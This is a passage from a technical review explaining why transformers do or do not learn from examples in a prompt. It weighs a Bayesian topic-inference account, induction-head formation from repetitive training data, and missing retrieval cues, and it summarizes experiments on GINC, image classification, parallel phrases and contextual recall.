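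Their clearest example has two kinds of text that are identical except for a name. "Mr." is always followed by "Dursley" in one kind and by "Wonka" in the other. A transition table pooled over both kinds gives each name a probability of one half after "Mr." A trained transformer was just as uncertain at the first name in a sequence, but afterwards predicted the correct name with high confidence. A recurrent network (the family that includes LSTMs), which cannot form induction heads, had practically the same loss as the transformer at each position. At least on this task, the structure of the data mattered more than the choice of network.

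Riechers and colleagues then increased the number of coins. With three coins that land heads 25%, 50% and 75% of the time, an ideal predictor shown the fair coin gets slightly worse at first. Before any flips it gives heads a probability of 0.50, and after one head it gives 0.58, because the head is evidence for the 75% coin. Its average loss rises from 0.693 to 0.707 before eventually falling. The transformers showed the same rise. This may be another reason why a few examples can be worse than none, besides the unfamiliar format that Xie and colleagues suspect.

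With an unlimited number of evenly spaced coins, the predictor's excess loss halves each time the number of flips doubles. The predictor infers the topic by counting, and its estimate for heads becomes (heads so far + 1) ÷ (flips so far + 2). The predictor would also count in the "a d" case if each document drew its own probabilities for "b", "c" and "d", with all combinations equally likely. The predicted probability of "d" would then rise from 1/3 to 1/2 after one "a d" and 3/5 after two. The range of topics in the corpus therefore determines whether an ideal predictor can learn a pattern from examples.

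All of these tests used prompts from the same source as the training data. Riechers and colleagues leave open how a network responds to other prompts, but expect this to depend on its architecture. Even on familiar data, with many coins, the transformers could not fit the first few positions unless each sequence began with a special start token.

### How closely trained networks follow the ideal

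Other experiments also find that trained transformers come close to the Bayesian ideal when the test comes from the training distribution. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer on two equally common families of tasks, chosen so that the ideal prediction could be calculated exactly. With enough training data, the transformer's predictions followed the ideal almost perfectly as the number of examples grew.

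Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison on GINC in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*. They generalized the formula for the "a b" prompts into a curve with adjustable topic probabilities, fitted it to the first 5% of each model's in-context curve, and used it to predict the rest. The Bayesian curve's average error, relative to the average measured value, was 0.049, compared with 0.062 for a power law, the best of three alternatives. The fitted topic probabilities were roughly equal, as they are in GINC. When all the formulas were fitted to the whole curve, they did about equally well, and one with no Bayesian basis fitted slightly better.

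The fitted curve has an extra coefficient for how much each example counts. It increased with example length, as the theory predicts, but more so in larger models. Network size would make no difference for an ideal predictor. The Bayesian formula describes the shape of the curves well, but this coefficient therefore absorbs part of the difference between real models and the ideal.

### Is a flat curve a failure?

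If topicless data makes a flat curve the best possible result, the model may not have failed. When it still gives "b" a probability of 0.49 after ten examples of "a b", that prediction is correct for its training corpus, because any other would increase its expected loss there. On this view, Xie and colleagues trained the model on one distribution and tested it on another.

This objection is right for an ideal predictor. A larger network, longer training or a better optimizer would only bring the curve closer to flat, and making it rise would require changing the data. The word "fail" still accurately describes the test, in which examples did not improve the answers, but it does not imply a defect in the model.

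In real models, however, training barely constrains the response to prompts that almost never occur in the data. Suppose the random corpus consisted of independent draws from 50 tokens, and a network had somehow acquired a rule for repeats. When the last ten tokens exactly match ten earlier ones, it predicts whatever came next the first time. The rule would be useless on random data, but it would have almost no effect on the loss, because the chance that even one such repeat occurs within any 1,024-token stretch of a 10-million-token corpus is about 1 in 20 million. Minimizing the loss would therefore not have removed the rule. So the objection explains why random data would not train the model to use examples, but not why the model lacked the ability entirely.

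The objection is also weaker for the one-topic corpus, where the model's accuracy of 20–26% was optimal only if most of the prompts came from topics that were not in its training data.

Flat curves can also occur where they are clearly not optimal. Arora and colleagues trained transformers of seven depths on GINC data with all five topics. Those with one or two layers did not learn in context, though deeper networks trained on the same data did infer the topics. A flat curve is therefore not enough to show that the corpus lacked topics.

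### Equal losses and unequal learning

This result also makes it more puzzling that models in the original experiment had almost the same validation loss but quite different accuracy on prompts. The two-layer transformer had a loss of 1.348 and did not learn in context, while the three-layer one had a loss of 1.341 and did.

Models with almost the same loss can behave very differently. If one token in 10,000 came from a context that resembles a prompt, a model could do 5 nats worse on each of those tokens and its average loss would rise by only 0.0005 nats. This arithmetic shows that such differences are possible, but it does not explain why deeper networks do better on prompts.

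Insufficient training probably explains part of the original puzzle. Xie and colleagues gave transformers of all sizes the same number of training steps, and Arora and colleagues found that the smaller ones had not finished learning. When they instead gave every model the same amount of computation, the 4-layer transformer made 20 passes through the data and reached a loss of 1.333, compared with five passes and a loss of 1.50 in the original experiment. Undertraining probably accounts for much of that model's low accuracy, and it weakens the evidence from the three ablations, which all used that model. It does not explain the difference between the 12-layer and 16-layer models, or why the LSTM outperformed both.

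Greater capacity may also raise accuracy without improving the model's use of examples. *Schema-learning and rebinding as mechanisms of in-context learning and emergence* (2023) reports GINC results for a different kind of sequence model, which gives each token a fixed number of hidden copies to represent its different contexts. On prompts with five-token examples, increasing the number of copies from 10 to 50 raised accuracy from 68% to 93% with no complete examples, and from 64% to 90% with 16 examples. Adding examples did not help at either capacity. In this model, at least, the gain seems to have come from better identification of the hidden state.

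Training may also favour some solutions over others with the same loss, a tendency known as implicit bias. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) found that larger language models did better on other tasks than smaller ones with the same loss. Models trained by standard methods also did better than models deliberately steered towards worse solutions with the same loss. The same could be true of GINC, but the paper did not test it.

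The Bayesian account is harder to test outside synthetic data, because the topics are unknown. If a model learns a task from examples, one can suppose that the corpus contained a suitable topic, and if it fails, that the topic was missing. Results can count against the account only when researchers control the topics or predict the shape of a curve before measuring it.

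## Second explanation: the training data never rewarded looking back at the context

The Bayesian account describes the best possible predictions for a given corpus, while the second explanation concerns how a network learns to make them. A transformer can use earlier text only through attention heads that retrieve information from it, and training strengthens those heads only if they reduce the loss. On this view, in-context learning requires training text whose patterns recur within a context window, the stretch of text the model processes at once. If earlier text in the window doesn't help predict the next token, the heads never develop, and the model can't use examples in a prompt.

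### The induction circuit step by step

Edelman and colleagues proved that two attention layers are enough to count the token transitions in a prompt, by writing down weights that do it. In their construction, the vector at each position has three slots, each large enough to identify one token. The first slot holds the position's own token, and the other two start out empty. Take the text "a b a c a b a", whose next token the model has to predict:

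1. In the first layer, every position attends to the position just before it and copies that token into its second slot.
2. In the second layer, the last position compares its own token, "a", with the second slot of every position. It finds a match wherever the previous token was "a".
3. It divides its attention equally among the matches and copies their own tokens into its third slot.
4. The output layer reads the prediction from the third slot.

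| Position | Own token | Previous token | Attention from the last position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | none | 0 |
| 2 | b | a | 1/3 |
| 3 | a | b | 0 |
| 4 | c | a | 1/3 |
| 5 | a | c | 0 |
| 6 | b | a | 1/3 |
| 7 | a | b | 0 |

The prediction is "b" with probability 2/3 and "c" with probability 1/3, which is the row for "a" in a transition table made from the prompt alone. Edelman and colleagues call this mechanism a statistical induction head because it averages over all earlier matches instead of copying from one.

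Their training sequences drew on all possible transition tables equally, so the ideal predictor adds one to each count before dividing, as with the evenly spaced coins. With a vocabulary of three tokens, it would give "b" a probability of 3/6, "c" 2/6 and "a" 1/6. As the text gets longer, the probabilities computed from the plain counts approach those of the ideal predictor.

Small transformers trained on this data learned the circuit in stages. They first gave every token the same probability, then predicted from how often each single token had occurred in the context. They stayed at that second stage for a long time before their loss suddenly dropped and they began to count transitions. One-layer transformers never learned to count transitions. When Edelman and colleagues changed the data so that single-token counts carried no information, the long plateau mostly disappeared and training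 went faster, so the simpler solution had apparently delayed the better one.

### Why random tokens do not train the circuit

The two halves of the circuit reduce the loss only when both are present, because the second layer searches for the copies of previous tokens that the first layer makes.

Edelman and colleagues worked out how training overcomes this in a simplified model with two adjustable parts. One sets how far back the first layer looks, and the other is a grid of scores that the second layer uses to match tokens. Both parts start out uniform. The first training step raises the scores for matching identical tokens about four times as much as the scores for different tokens, so the second layer starts to improve. This step gives the first layer no useful signal, because it mostly favours looking at the current token. Looking back by one token becomes the dominant setting only in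 the second step, when the matching has begun to work.

Random tokens would remove the signal that starts this process. Suppose that every token is an independent draw from a vocabulary of 50. Training adjusts the score for "b" in proportion to the difference between the model's probability for "b" and what actually came next. Averaged over the data, this difference is:

P(b) − 1/50

When 50 tokens are equally likely at every position, "b" comes next one time in 50 whatever came before. If the model already gives "b" a probability of 1/50, training makes no adjustment on average. An attention head that raised the probability of "b" after "a b … a" would put it above 1/50, and training would push it back down. That pressure would be strong, because each token occurs about 20 times in a window of 1,024 and the head would act at almost every position. The most likely reading of Xie and colleagues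 is that their random corpus was data of this kind.

Random text contains plenty of repetition, so repeated tokens alone don't reward looking back at the context. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, separated two properties of repetition. Frequency is how often a token that was followed by a different token appears again ("a b … a"). Reliability is how often the same successor then follows it again ("a b … a b"). They used the transition statistics of English web pages to generate text with chosen values of both properties, and trained 60 two-layer transformers, one for each combination.

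When the frequency was 10%, induction heads formed at every reliability above 20%, but they never formed at a reliability of 10%, even when the frequency was 90%. If tokens are drawn independently from a set of 50, the token that last followed a given token follows it again only 2% of the time. That is well below the reliability at which induction heads formed, though the comparison is loose because the transformers in these experiments had a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens and read only 64 tokens at a time.

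Aoyama and colleagues also built data in which the underlying distribution of each token did not depend on the token before it, then imposed repetition on top. By their main measure, which tests whether a head attends to the right earlier position, no induction heads formed even when frequency and reliability were both 90%. This is surprising, because the repetition made the earlier context useful for prediction. Other measures showed partial induction-like behaviour in some of these models, so the failure may be less complete than the main measure suggests.

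### Bursty data and exact copies

The idea that in-context learning depends on such properties of the data goes back to Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They trained transformers on sequences of labelled images that ended with an image to classify. In-context learning improved when the data was bursty (images of the same class came in clusters), when the images within a class varied more, and when class membership changed. Each of these made the models worse at recalling labels from their weights. Only a skewed distribution, with a few common classes and many rare ones, produced both abilities together.

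Skew may matter less for the circuit itself. In tests by Aoyama and colleagues, it made a difference only when the frequency and reliability of repetition were near the threshold for induction heads to form. At a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 30%, heads formed only in data that combined a skewed distribution with groups of similar tokens. When repetition was frequent and reliable, they formed with any distribution, as long as each token depended on the one before.

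Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Across Modalities* that exact repetition matters more than burstiness. They reused the image setup, with eight labelled images and a ninth to classify in each training sequence. In 90% of the sequences, the context contained images of the same class as the ninth. In one version these were three different images of that class, and in another they were copies of the ninth image. The tests used classes not in the training data.

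On handwritten characters, training sequences with different images of the same class were enough to produce in-context learning, but including even one exact copy made it more accurate and more stable during training. On photographs of objects and textures from three other datasets, and on 15 classes from ImageNet, in-context learning appeared only when the training sequences contained exact copies.

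Bratulić and colleagues explain this by the way one half of the circuit depends on the other. Copying information from the previous position is useless until the network can recognize that two images show the same kind of object, which is hard when the photographs differ. When the images are identical, matching them is trivial, so the copying half can develop. In a three-layer model with one head per layer, attention to the previous position formed only in training with exact copies.

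Text naturally contains repeated phrases. Bratulić and colleagues counted them in 50 million tokens from each of three text collections and found many within windows of 2,048 tokens. For example, one Wikipedia list of centaurs repeats the description "attended Pirithous' wedding, fought against the Lapiths and fled" for many of its characters. However, the researchers' training experiments used only images and recordings of brain activity, so the claim that these repetitions matter for language models is based on an analogy with those experiments.

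They also found that in-context learning competes with memorization. In experiments without exact copies, in-context learning improved as the number of training classes rose from 200 to 1,600, which made the labels harder to memorize. With only 200 classes, in-context learning appeared when they reassigned labels at random in 20% of sequences. If the weights can already supply the answer, looking back at the context barely reduces the loss further, even when the context also contains the answer.

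### Removing parallel phrases from real text

Ordinary text often contains two phrases built on the same template, though it rarely contains lists of questions and answers. *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) calls such a pair a parallel structure and gives the example of a medical text that mentions "mortality rates again in 2015" and, later, "infant mortality in 2013". A model that uses the first phrase to predict the end of the second is doing something close to learning from an example.

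To find these pairs automatically, they trained GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, for one step on a batch of phrases from a text, then measured how much this raised the probability of the final token in later phrases. A large rise suggested that an earlier phrase and the later one shared a pattern. They replaced the final tokens of the highest-scoring later phrases with random tokens and continued training four sizes of GPT-2, from 117 million to 1.6 billion weights, on the altered text.

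The models were then tested on nine simple tasks, such as changing a verb's tense or recognizing a palindrome, with 64 to 128 examples in the prompt. The table shows how far their accuracy above random guessing fell, on average, relative to models trained further on unaltered text.

| Tokens that Chen and colleagues replaced | Relative loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random tokens | 1.5% |
| Tokens that depend on distant text, except in parallel structures | 17.5% |
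| Parallel structures, except verbatim repeats | 37.9% |
| All parallel structures | 51.1% |

The second row matters because parallel phrases are often far apart, 343 tokens on average. If any long-range connection trained a model to use its context, replacing other connections should have done similar damage. The third row shows that literal repetition accounts for only part of the effect. Even with all verbatim repeats left in place, accuracy on a task that only required copying the input fell by 82%.

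Noisy training might also have damaged the models' knowledge of the tasks. To check, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 128 examples of each task. Models trained on data with the parallel structures removed scored within half a percentage point of models trained on data with random tokens removed, so removing the parallel structures had mostly damaged the models' ability to learn from the prompt.

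The experiment is weaker evidence about where the ability comes from. The models could already learn in context before the altered training began, and the random tokens appeared where a template predicted something else. This trained the models not to rely on templates, which is a stronger intervention than training from scratch on text without templates. The effect was also smaller in larger models. Based on the averages that Chen and colleagues report, the smallest model lost about 71% of its accuracy and the two largest lost 37% to 38%.

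### Learning from words that occur together

A model can complete some prompts that look like in-context learning without a circuit for looking back at the context. *From Unstructured Data to In-Context Learning* (Wibisono and Wang, 2024) begins with a test of LLaMA 2, a language model from Meta. After six examples of countries and their capitals, the model named the next capital correctly 96% of the time if it was also the country's largest city, but only 58% if it was not. Large cities come up more often in text, so Wibisono and Wang asked how much a model could achieve just by learning which words occur together.

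They studied a continuous bag-of-words model, an older design that predicts a missing word from the other words in the sentence and ignores their order. Suppose there are K word pairs, such as countries and capitals, and L filler words. Every training sentence has S words: one pair and S − 2 different fillers. Wibisono and Wang proved that a model trained with squared error completes a prompt of n example pairs correctly if and only if:

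2n + 1 < KL(S−1)³ ÷ [(K+L)(S−2)²(S−1) + K(S−2)(S−1)² − 2(S−2)⁴]

For 10 pairs, 20 fillers and sentences of 8 words, the right side is about 8.7, so the model is correct with up to three examples and wrong with four or more. The simulations match this, with perfect accuracy for no examples and for two, and zero accuracy for four. The country in the last position is enough for the model to predict its capital. Adding examples never improves accuracy and can reduce it, so the model is recalling a stored pair.

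Their second theorem is closer to in-context learning. Each country now has two partners, a capital and a currency, and each training sentence contains either two capital pairs or two currency pairs. After examples with capitals, the model gives the next country's capital a higher probability than its currency, and the reverse after examples with currencies, because capitals appear in sentences with other capitals and never with currencies. The corpus has the same structure as the sorted corpus of nationalities and occupations, with the kind of pair as the topic.

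Simulations confirmed that this structure matters. The model chose the right kind of partner every time when some sentences contained two pairs of the same kind and others had one or none. It chose at random between capital and currency when no sentence had more than one pair and the fillers were equally common in both kinds of sentence.

A transformer's sensitivity to order can be a disadvantage. Wibisono and Wang wrote a small corpus about ten countries. The capital could come anywhere in a sentence, but the three-letter Olympic code always came directly after the country's name. They trained a bag-of-words model and a five-layer transformer on this corpus.

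| Model and task | 1 example | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words, capital | 81% | 82% | 78% | 73% | 65% |
| Bag of words, code | 15% | 38% | 59% | 71% | 79% |
| Transformer, capital | 0% | 15% | 34% | 22% | 7% |
| Transformer, code | 100% | 77% | 78% | 97% | 99% |

The transformer did well only on the codes, whose layout in the corpus matched the prompts. Even this result is doubtful evidence of in-context learning. Each code always came directly after its country, so a model could predict it using only a table of token transitions.

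### Word pairs seen only in fixed positions

Wibisono and Wang's most instructive failure uses a corpus from which a network can learn every word pair perfectly. Each sentence has six words. The first is a word aᵢ, the last is its partner bᵢ, and the four in between are random fillers:

```
training:   a1  p  q  r  s  b1
            a2  s  p  p  q  b2
            a3  r  q  s  p  b3

prompt:     a1  b1  a2  b2  a3  →  ?
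```

Anyone who knew the pairs would answer b3. The prompt has five words, so the answer also falls in the sixth position, where partners always occur in training. Wibisono and Wang trained transformers on 50,000 such sentences, using one or five layers, two vector sizes and two ways of encoding position. None of the eight combinations averaged more than 1% accuracy over ten runs.

They also give a proof for sentences with any even number of fillers. Its idea is that the training loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each position in the sentence. A large enough network that knows the position of every word can minimize each term on its own:

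| Position | What occurs there in training | Best prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any of the a-words | Every a-word equally likely |
| 2 to 5 | A random filler | Every filler equally likely |
| 6 | The partner of the first word | That partner, with certainty |

Applying these rules to prompts gives the wrong answer at every length:

| Prompt | Position of the answer | Correct answer | Prediction by the rules |
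|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 2 | b1 | Any filler |
| a1 b1 a2 | 4 | b2 | Any filler |
| a1 b1 a2 b2 a3 | 6 | b3 | b1 |

The first two prompts fail because the network has learned to predict fillers in those positions. In the third, it looks back and produces a partner, but for the word in position 1. Every training sentence rewarded looking back to a fixed position, since the last word depends on the word five places earlier. Training never rewarded searching for the most recent a-word. No sentence contained two pairs, so training also never rewarded using one pair as a guide to another.

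The proof has a gap, because the rules in the table are just one way to minimize the training loss. Only the first of the three prompts can occur in training, where position 2 always has a filler, so the loss doesn't depend on how a network continues the other two. Another way to minimize it is to predict, in position 6, the partner of the most recent a-word. This gives the same predictions on the training sentences, because each has only one a-word, but it gives b3 on the third prompt. The theorem therefore shows that a perfectly trained network can fail on that prompt, and the experiments show that actual networks did. The reported accuracies don't show whether their wrong answer was b1.

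Wibisono and Wang's claim that the failure is independent of architecture holds for the transformers they tested. But their first theorem implies that a bag-of-words model trained on almost the same sentences would complete short prompts correctly, because it cannot represent positions. The corpus contains the information needed for the answer, but whether a model can use it in a new layout depends on how the model stores it.

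Unlike the random corpus, this one contains the pair a3 and b3 in thousands of sentences, but never the token transition from a3 to b3.

They repeated the test with more natural sentences, such as "Paramaribo stands as capital of Suriname", in which the capital came first and the country last. A five-layer transformer scored zero with one to five examples. If the prompts named each country before its capital, as in their other tests, the order was the reverse of that in the sentences. The transformer would then have had to overcome both the reversed order and the fixed positions, so the result cannot show that fixed positions alone caused the failure.

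In a related experiment, Wibisono and Wang trained transformers on sentences of the form "a b a c d c", where each block repeats its first word, and tested them on new pairs of words. With vectors of 100 numbers and learned position encodings, accuracy was 100%. It fell to zero when they inserted one irrelevant word at random into every training sentence but not into the prompts. A training sentence that has reached its sixth word without an irrelevant one must have it next, so the best prediction is an irrelevant word. When they inserted three irrelevant words together and kept the blocks whole, accuracy returned to 100%.

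### Adding and removing the reward for copying

If induction heads drive in-context learning, adding text that trains them should help. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this on models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion weights. They mixed snippets into ordinary training text. Each snippet was 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. Other versions repeated the tokens in reverse order or used both directions. The chance that a snippet came before a piece of text fell from 50% to zero over training. All models of the same size received the same amount of computation.

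| | 0.13 billion | 0.5 billion | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score, ordinary text | 22.7 | 23.6 | 24.2 |
| Benchmark score, best version with snippets | 22.5 | 23.9 | 24.3 |
| Perplexity, ordinary text | 21.8 | 16.0 | 14.1 |
| Perplexity, forward snippets | 25.8 | 17.9 | 14.9 |
| Loss from disabling induction heads, ordinary text | 22.6% | 14.6% | 19.5% |
| Loss from disabling induction heads, forward snippets | 4.9% | 10.3% | 14.5% |

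The benchmark scores, averaged over 14 standard tests with a few examples in the prompt, hardly changed. On 19 simpler tasks designed to test learning from examples, the largest model did clearly better without snippets. The snippets also raised perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, at every model size.

The last two rows show how much accuracy on the simpler tasks fell when Sabry and Belz disabled the 2% of heads in each layer with the highest induction scores. The models trained on ordinary text depended more on those heads. A network can therefore have active induction heads that contribute little to its answers. But the figures for the smallest model are noisy. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads in the version trained on ordinary text raised accuracy by 17%.

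Sabry and Belz conclude that the snippets reliably increased induction activity, but their measurements support this mainly for the two smaller model sizes, where strong induction heads appeared two or three layers earlier in the network. At 1 billion weights, the model trained on ordinary text had the earlier and stronger induction heads. The snippets also replaced natural text, which may explain some of the harm.

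The experiment tests whether more repetition helps when the training data already has plenty, so it gives little evidence about a model trained without any. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) came closer to that case in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained a model with 1 billion weights on ordinary text but left out of the loss every token that completed a repeat of an earlier two-token sequence. These tokens made up 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens. They stayed in the model's input, but training no longer rewarded the model for predicting them.

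On random sequences repeated once, which test copying, the altered model's accuracy ended up 66% lower than an ordinary model's. Early in training, the ordinary model scored 93.7% on this test and the altered one 13.3%. A third model, for which Şahin and colleagues left out the same number of tokens at random, scored 93.5%, so the choice of tokens caused the drop. Only one of the altered model's 128 attention heads ever became a strong induction head by their measure, compared with 12 in the ordinary model.

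The altered model could still learn from examples. Şahin and colleagues gave both models 34 tasks that require a new answer, such as "Cairo" after examples of other countries and capitals. With five examples, the altered model averaged 19.5% and the ordinary one 20.6%. Some tasks had only a few possible answers, so a model could sometimes be right by repeating an answer from the examples. When none of the examples contained the correct answer, the altered model did better, with 22.1% against 15.1%. These accuracies are low, and the main comparison uses one training run for each model, though two further runs and a larger pair of models showed similar trends.

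The prompt about Marie Curie is a task of this kind. For such tasks, in-context learning can apparently develop without the model first learning to copy literally. The result is compatible with Chen and colleagues' broader claim, because training still rewarded the model for completing parallel phrases that were not exact repeats.

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much a model's prediction error falls over the course of a text. By that measure, the altered model got worse during training, even though its accuracy on the new-answer tasks rose. On ordinary text, the measure mostly tracks copying.

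### Agreement and conflict with the Bayesian account

Under both explanations, a model trained on independent random tokens will not learn to use its context. Edelman and colleagues explicitly adopt the Bayesian view and treat the induction circuit as the way a transformer carries out the inference. Parallel structures also resemble topics, because if training on one phrase improves the prediction of another, the two probably share some hidden regularity.

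The GINC experiments show that repetition within a window cannot be the whole explanation. In both the one-topic and the five-topic corpus, each document comes from a single topic, and all topics are made by the same recipe, so a typical document repeats itself about as much in both. Yet only the model trained on five topics learned in context, a difference that repetition alone would not explain. The doubt about the source of the one-topic prompts also applies to this comparison.

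The second explanation can account for this if the reward for looking back depends on what the weights already contain. With one topic, a network can store the probabilities of all the moves between properties, and counts from the prompt would only give noisier estimates of them. With five topics, no single set of stored probabilities is right for every document. Looking back still helps to identify the current entity in the one-topic corpus, but training there never rewards looking back to find the topic. This version of the second explanation is very close to the first.

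The two accounts still disagree about what a network needs in order to learn. An ideal predictor needs only useful information in the context. The circuit account adds that training must be able to find a way to use that information, and whether it can may depend on details that don't matter to an ideal predictor. The image experiments support this, because replacing different pictures of a class with exact copies made in-context learning possible without adding any new classes. But the experiments are not conclusive, since the networks could also memorize the training labels, and an ideal predictor that knew the labels would have had little use for the context.

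Fixed positions are a problem for both accounts. Every prompt with at least one complete pair has zero probability under the process that generated Wibisono and Wang's training sentences, so Bayes' rule gives no posterior and no prediction. The circuit account correctly suggests that the networks would lack a rule for finding the latest a-word, but it does not explain why they didn't learn one, since such a rule would have fitted the data equally well.

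The sharpest conflict is over patterns that no training topic contains, such as the repeated "a d". An induction head would continue this pattern, but an ideal predictor for the two-topic corpus would not. Experimental results are mixed. Bratulić and colleagues' networks used labelled examples to classify images from classes they had never seen. Wibisono and Wang trained transformers on blocks that repeat their first word, as in "a b a", then tested them on prompts whose blocks repeat the second, as in "a b b". The transformers scored at most 1%, and the paper's theorem predicts that such a model will keep repeating the first word no matter how many examples it sees.

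## Third explanation: the model has the knowledge but the prompt lacks the cue that retrieves it

In Wibisono and Wang's fixed-position corpus, a network could learn every word pair and still fail to complete one in a new layout. The third explanation generalizes from failures like this one, where a model has stored a fact but can't retrieve it. Ordinary text contains cues to which fact comes next, and a model learns to use those cues to retrieve facts, but a prompt of bare examples lacks them.

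*Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with landmarks. Suppose a model has learned the country and year of each landmark from descriptions. Given the prompt "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," it should answer "Greece". As with the Curie prompt, the model has to infer from the examples what kind of fact is wanted, then recall the right one, an ability the paper calls contextual recall.

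### Training text with a cue for each fact

Vasudeva and colleagues generated an artificial language to test whether ordinary training produces contextual recall. The language has 256 subjects (the landmarks) and eight attribute types, such as country and year. Every subject has one value for each type. One type has 256 possible values and the other seven have 32 each.

A fact consists of a subject, 80 connecting tokens and a value. The connecting tokens stand in for wording such as "one of the wonders of". Each attribute type has its own transition table for generating them, so no single token names the type, but the pattern of transitions reveals it. A training sequence contains five facts about one subject, and the program draws the type of each fact at random. (It replaces about a fifth of the facts with filler text from a separate table.)

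```
training:   Parthenon [80 tokens, country pattern] Greece | Parthenon [80 tokens, year pattern] ...

prompt:     Niagara Falls Canada | Colosseum Italy | Parthenon  →  ?
```

The model was a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer. It trained on about 1.3 million of these sequences, all freshly generated.

### Near-zero accuracy and how fine-tuning restores it

On new text in the training format, the model first learned to predict some value of the right type, then the exact value, and reached high accuracy. On prompts, its accuracy stayed "near-zero", according to Vasudeva and colleagues. They graph both results but give no exact figures.

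A missing cue alone should not bring accuracy close to zero. A model that recalled the Parthenon's eight values and picked one at random would be right 12.5% of the time. The fixed-position problem probably also lowers the score. In the training text, a value never comes straight after a subject, so the model has learned to predict a connecting token there.

Vasudeva and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on prompts about half of the subjects, using about 1% as many tokens as the original training. Afterward, the model could also complete prompts that ended with one of the other 128 subjects. The fine-tuning data contained no facts about those subjects, so the model must have already stored the facts and gained a new way to retrieve them.

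Fine-tuning also worked on text that didn't match the prompts. Each sequence gave the same type of fact about several subjects, with one to five connecting tokens per fact. The first connecting token carries no information about the type, because every connecting token is equally likely to come first, and the next four are too few to identify the type reliably. The model could therefore predict the answer better by using the values in earlier examples. The varying length also kept it from learning a fixed position for the answer. It learned this format first and bare prompts somewhat later, and it needed about as many subjects as with direct fine-tuning on prompts.

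*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) also suggests that fine-tuning mostly exposes knowledge a large language model already has. The study fine-tuned a model on identifiers from the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of gene functions, and tested it on terms left out of the fine-tuning, all of which the model had at first answered wrongly. For 40 of these terms, the model had produced the right identifier at least once when sampled with a lot of randomness, and its answers for these were much more likely to improve. Improvement on the other 338 was negligible.

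### Comparison with a corpus without topics

Unlike the corpora behind the first explanation, which had no topics to learn, the training text here contains attribute types that the model must distinguish to predict it. The model identifies these types from the connecting tokens, which the prompt omits. Of the three kinds of mismatch described earlier, this is closest to the one in which the corpus has the right topic but no text laid out like the prompt.

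The remedy depends on whether the model already has the knowledge. A model trained on independent random tokens would have to learn the whole language during fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on half the subjects could not teach it facts about the other half.

But the training text lacked more than the prompt's format:

| Text | Subject | Attribute type | Connecting tokens per fact |
|---|---|---|---|
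| Original training | Same throughout | Drawn again for each fact | 80 |
| Prompts | Changes between examples | Same throughout | None |
| Fine-tuning with short connecting text | Changes between examples | Same throughout | 1 to 5 |

In the original training text, the types of earlier facts don't help predict the type of the next one, so an ideal predictor would learn to ignore them, as it would ignore earlier lines in the mixed corpus of nationalities and occupations. Examples therefore shouldn't help under the first explanation either. They also shouldn't help under the second, because training never rewarded looking back at earlier values to find the type. Under the third explanation, the model already has the facts and the types, and lacks only a way to get from the examples to the type.

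The experiment doesn't isolate the missing cue, because the prompts differ from the training text in every column of the table. Prompts that kept all 80 connecting tokens but changed the subject between examples would show how much of the failure comes from the other differences.

### A construction with two attention heads

Vasudeva and colleagues also worked out how attention could perform contextual recall in a simpler setting. There, a single token that names the type, called a relation token, replaces the pattern of transitions and appears at a random position among the connecting tokens. In both the training text and the prompts, a separator before every value signals that a value comes next.

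They wrote down weights for a model with one layer of attention heads and nothing else, which predicts the value in the training text perfectly. Two of its heads do the recall:

1. The relation head attends to the latest relation token and adds 1 to the score of every value of that type.
2. The subject head attends to the subject and subtracts 1 from the score of every value that doesn't belong to it.

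For a sentence about the Parthenon's country, the scores would be:

| Candidate | Relation head | Subject head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Italy | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| The Parthenon's year | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The Colosseum's year | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Both heads fail on the bare prompt. The relation head finds no relation token and adds nothing. The subject head, which was trained on sequences with only one subject each, spreads its attention evenly over all three landmarks. The values of those landmarks then lose 2/3 of a point each and all other values lose a full point, so tokens that aren't values score higher than every value.

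A second set of weights solves the prompt. The subject head now attends most to the last subject, which is just before the final separator. The relation head attends to the values in the examples, and each value raises the scores of all values of its type, so "Canada" and "Italy" both raise the score of every country. The weights that link subjects to their values stay the same.

Vasudeva and colleagues prove that gradient descent can move the model from the first set of weights to close to the second in one or two steps. The relation head needs two steps because it must first learn which values belong together. Until then, its output is the same wherever it attends in the prompt, so training doesn't change its attention. The two halves of the induction circuit depend on each other in a similar way. The proof starts from the idealized weights, averages over all possible prompts, and assumes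 that fine-tuning covers every value of every type.

That last assumption explains why half of the subjects can be enough. If 256 subjects share 32 countries, each country belongs to about eight subjects, so a random 128 subjects will usually cover all or nearly all of the countries. But for the type with 256 values, each subject may have its own value. Taken literally, the construction would then fail on that type for every subject left out of the fine-tuning, which is about one in eight prompts about those subjects. In experiments with 32 or 64 fine-tuning subjects, accuracy on the remaining subjects did rise with the number of distinct values in the fine-tuning data.

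In a trained one-layer model with three heads, two of the heads behaved much as in the construction, both before and after fine-tuning. A different random starting point can lead to another solution, in which the subject head raises the subject's own values instead of suppressing the others.

Researchers have found similar heads in large language models. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes heads that attend to the words for a relation and raise the scores of many answers of the right type, almost regardless of the subject. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Todd, Li and colleagues found that the heads that matter most for tasks such as naming capitals attend mainly to the answers in the examples, as the relation head does after fine-tuning.

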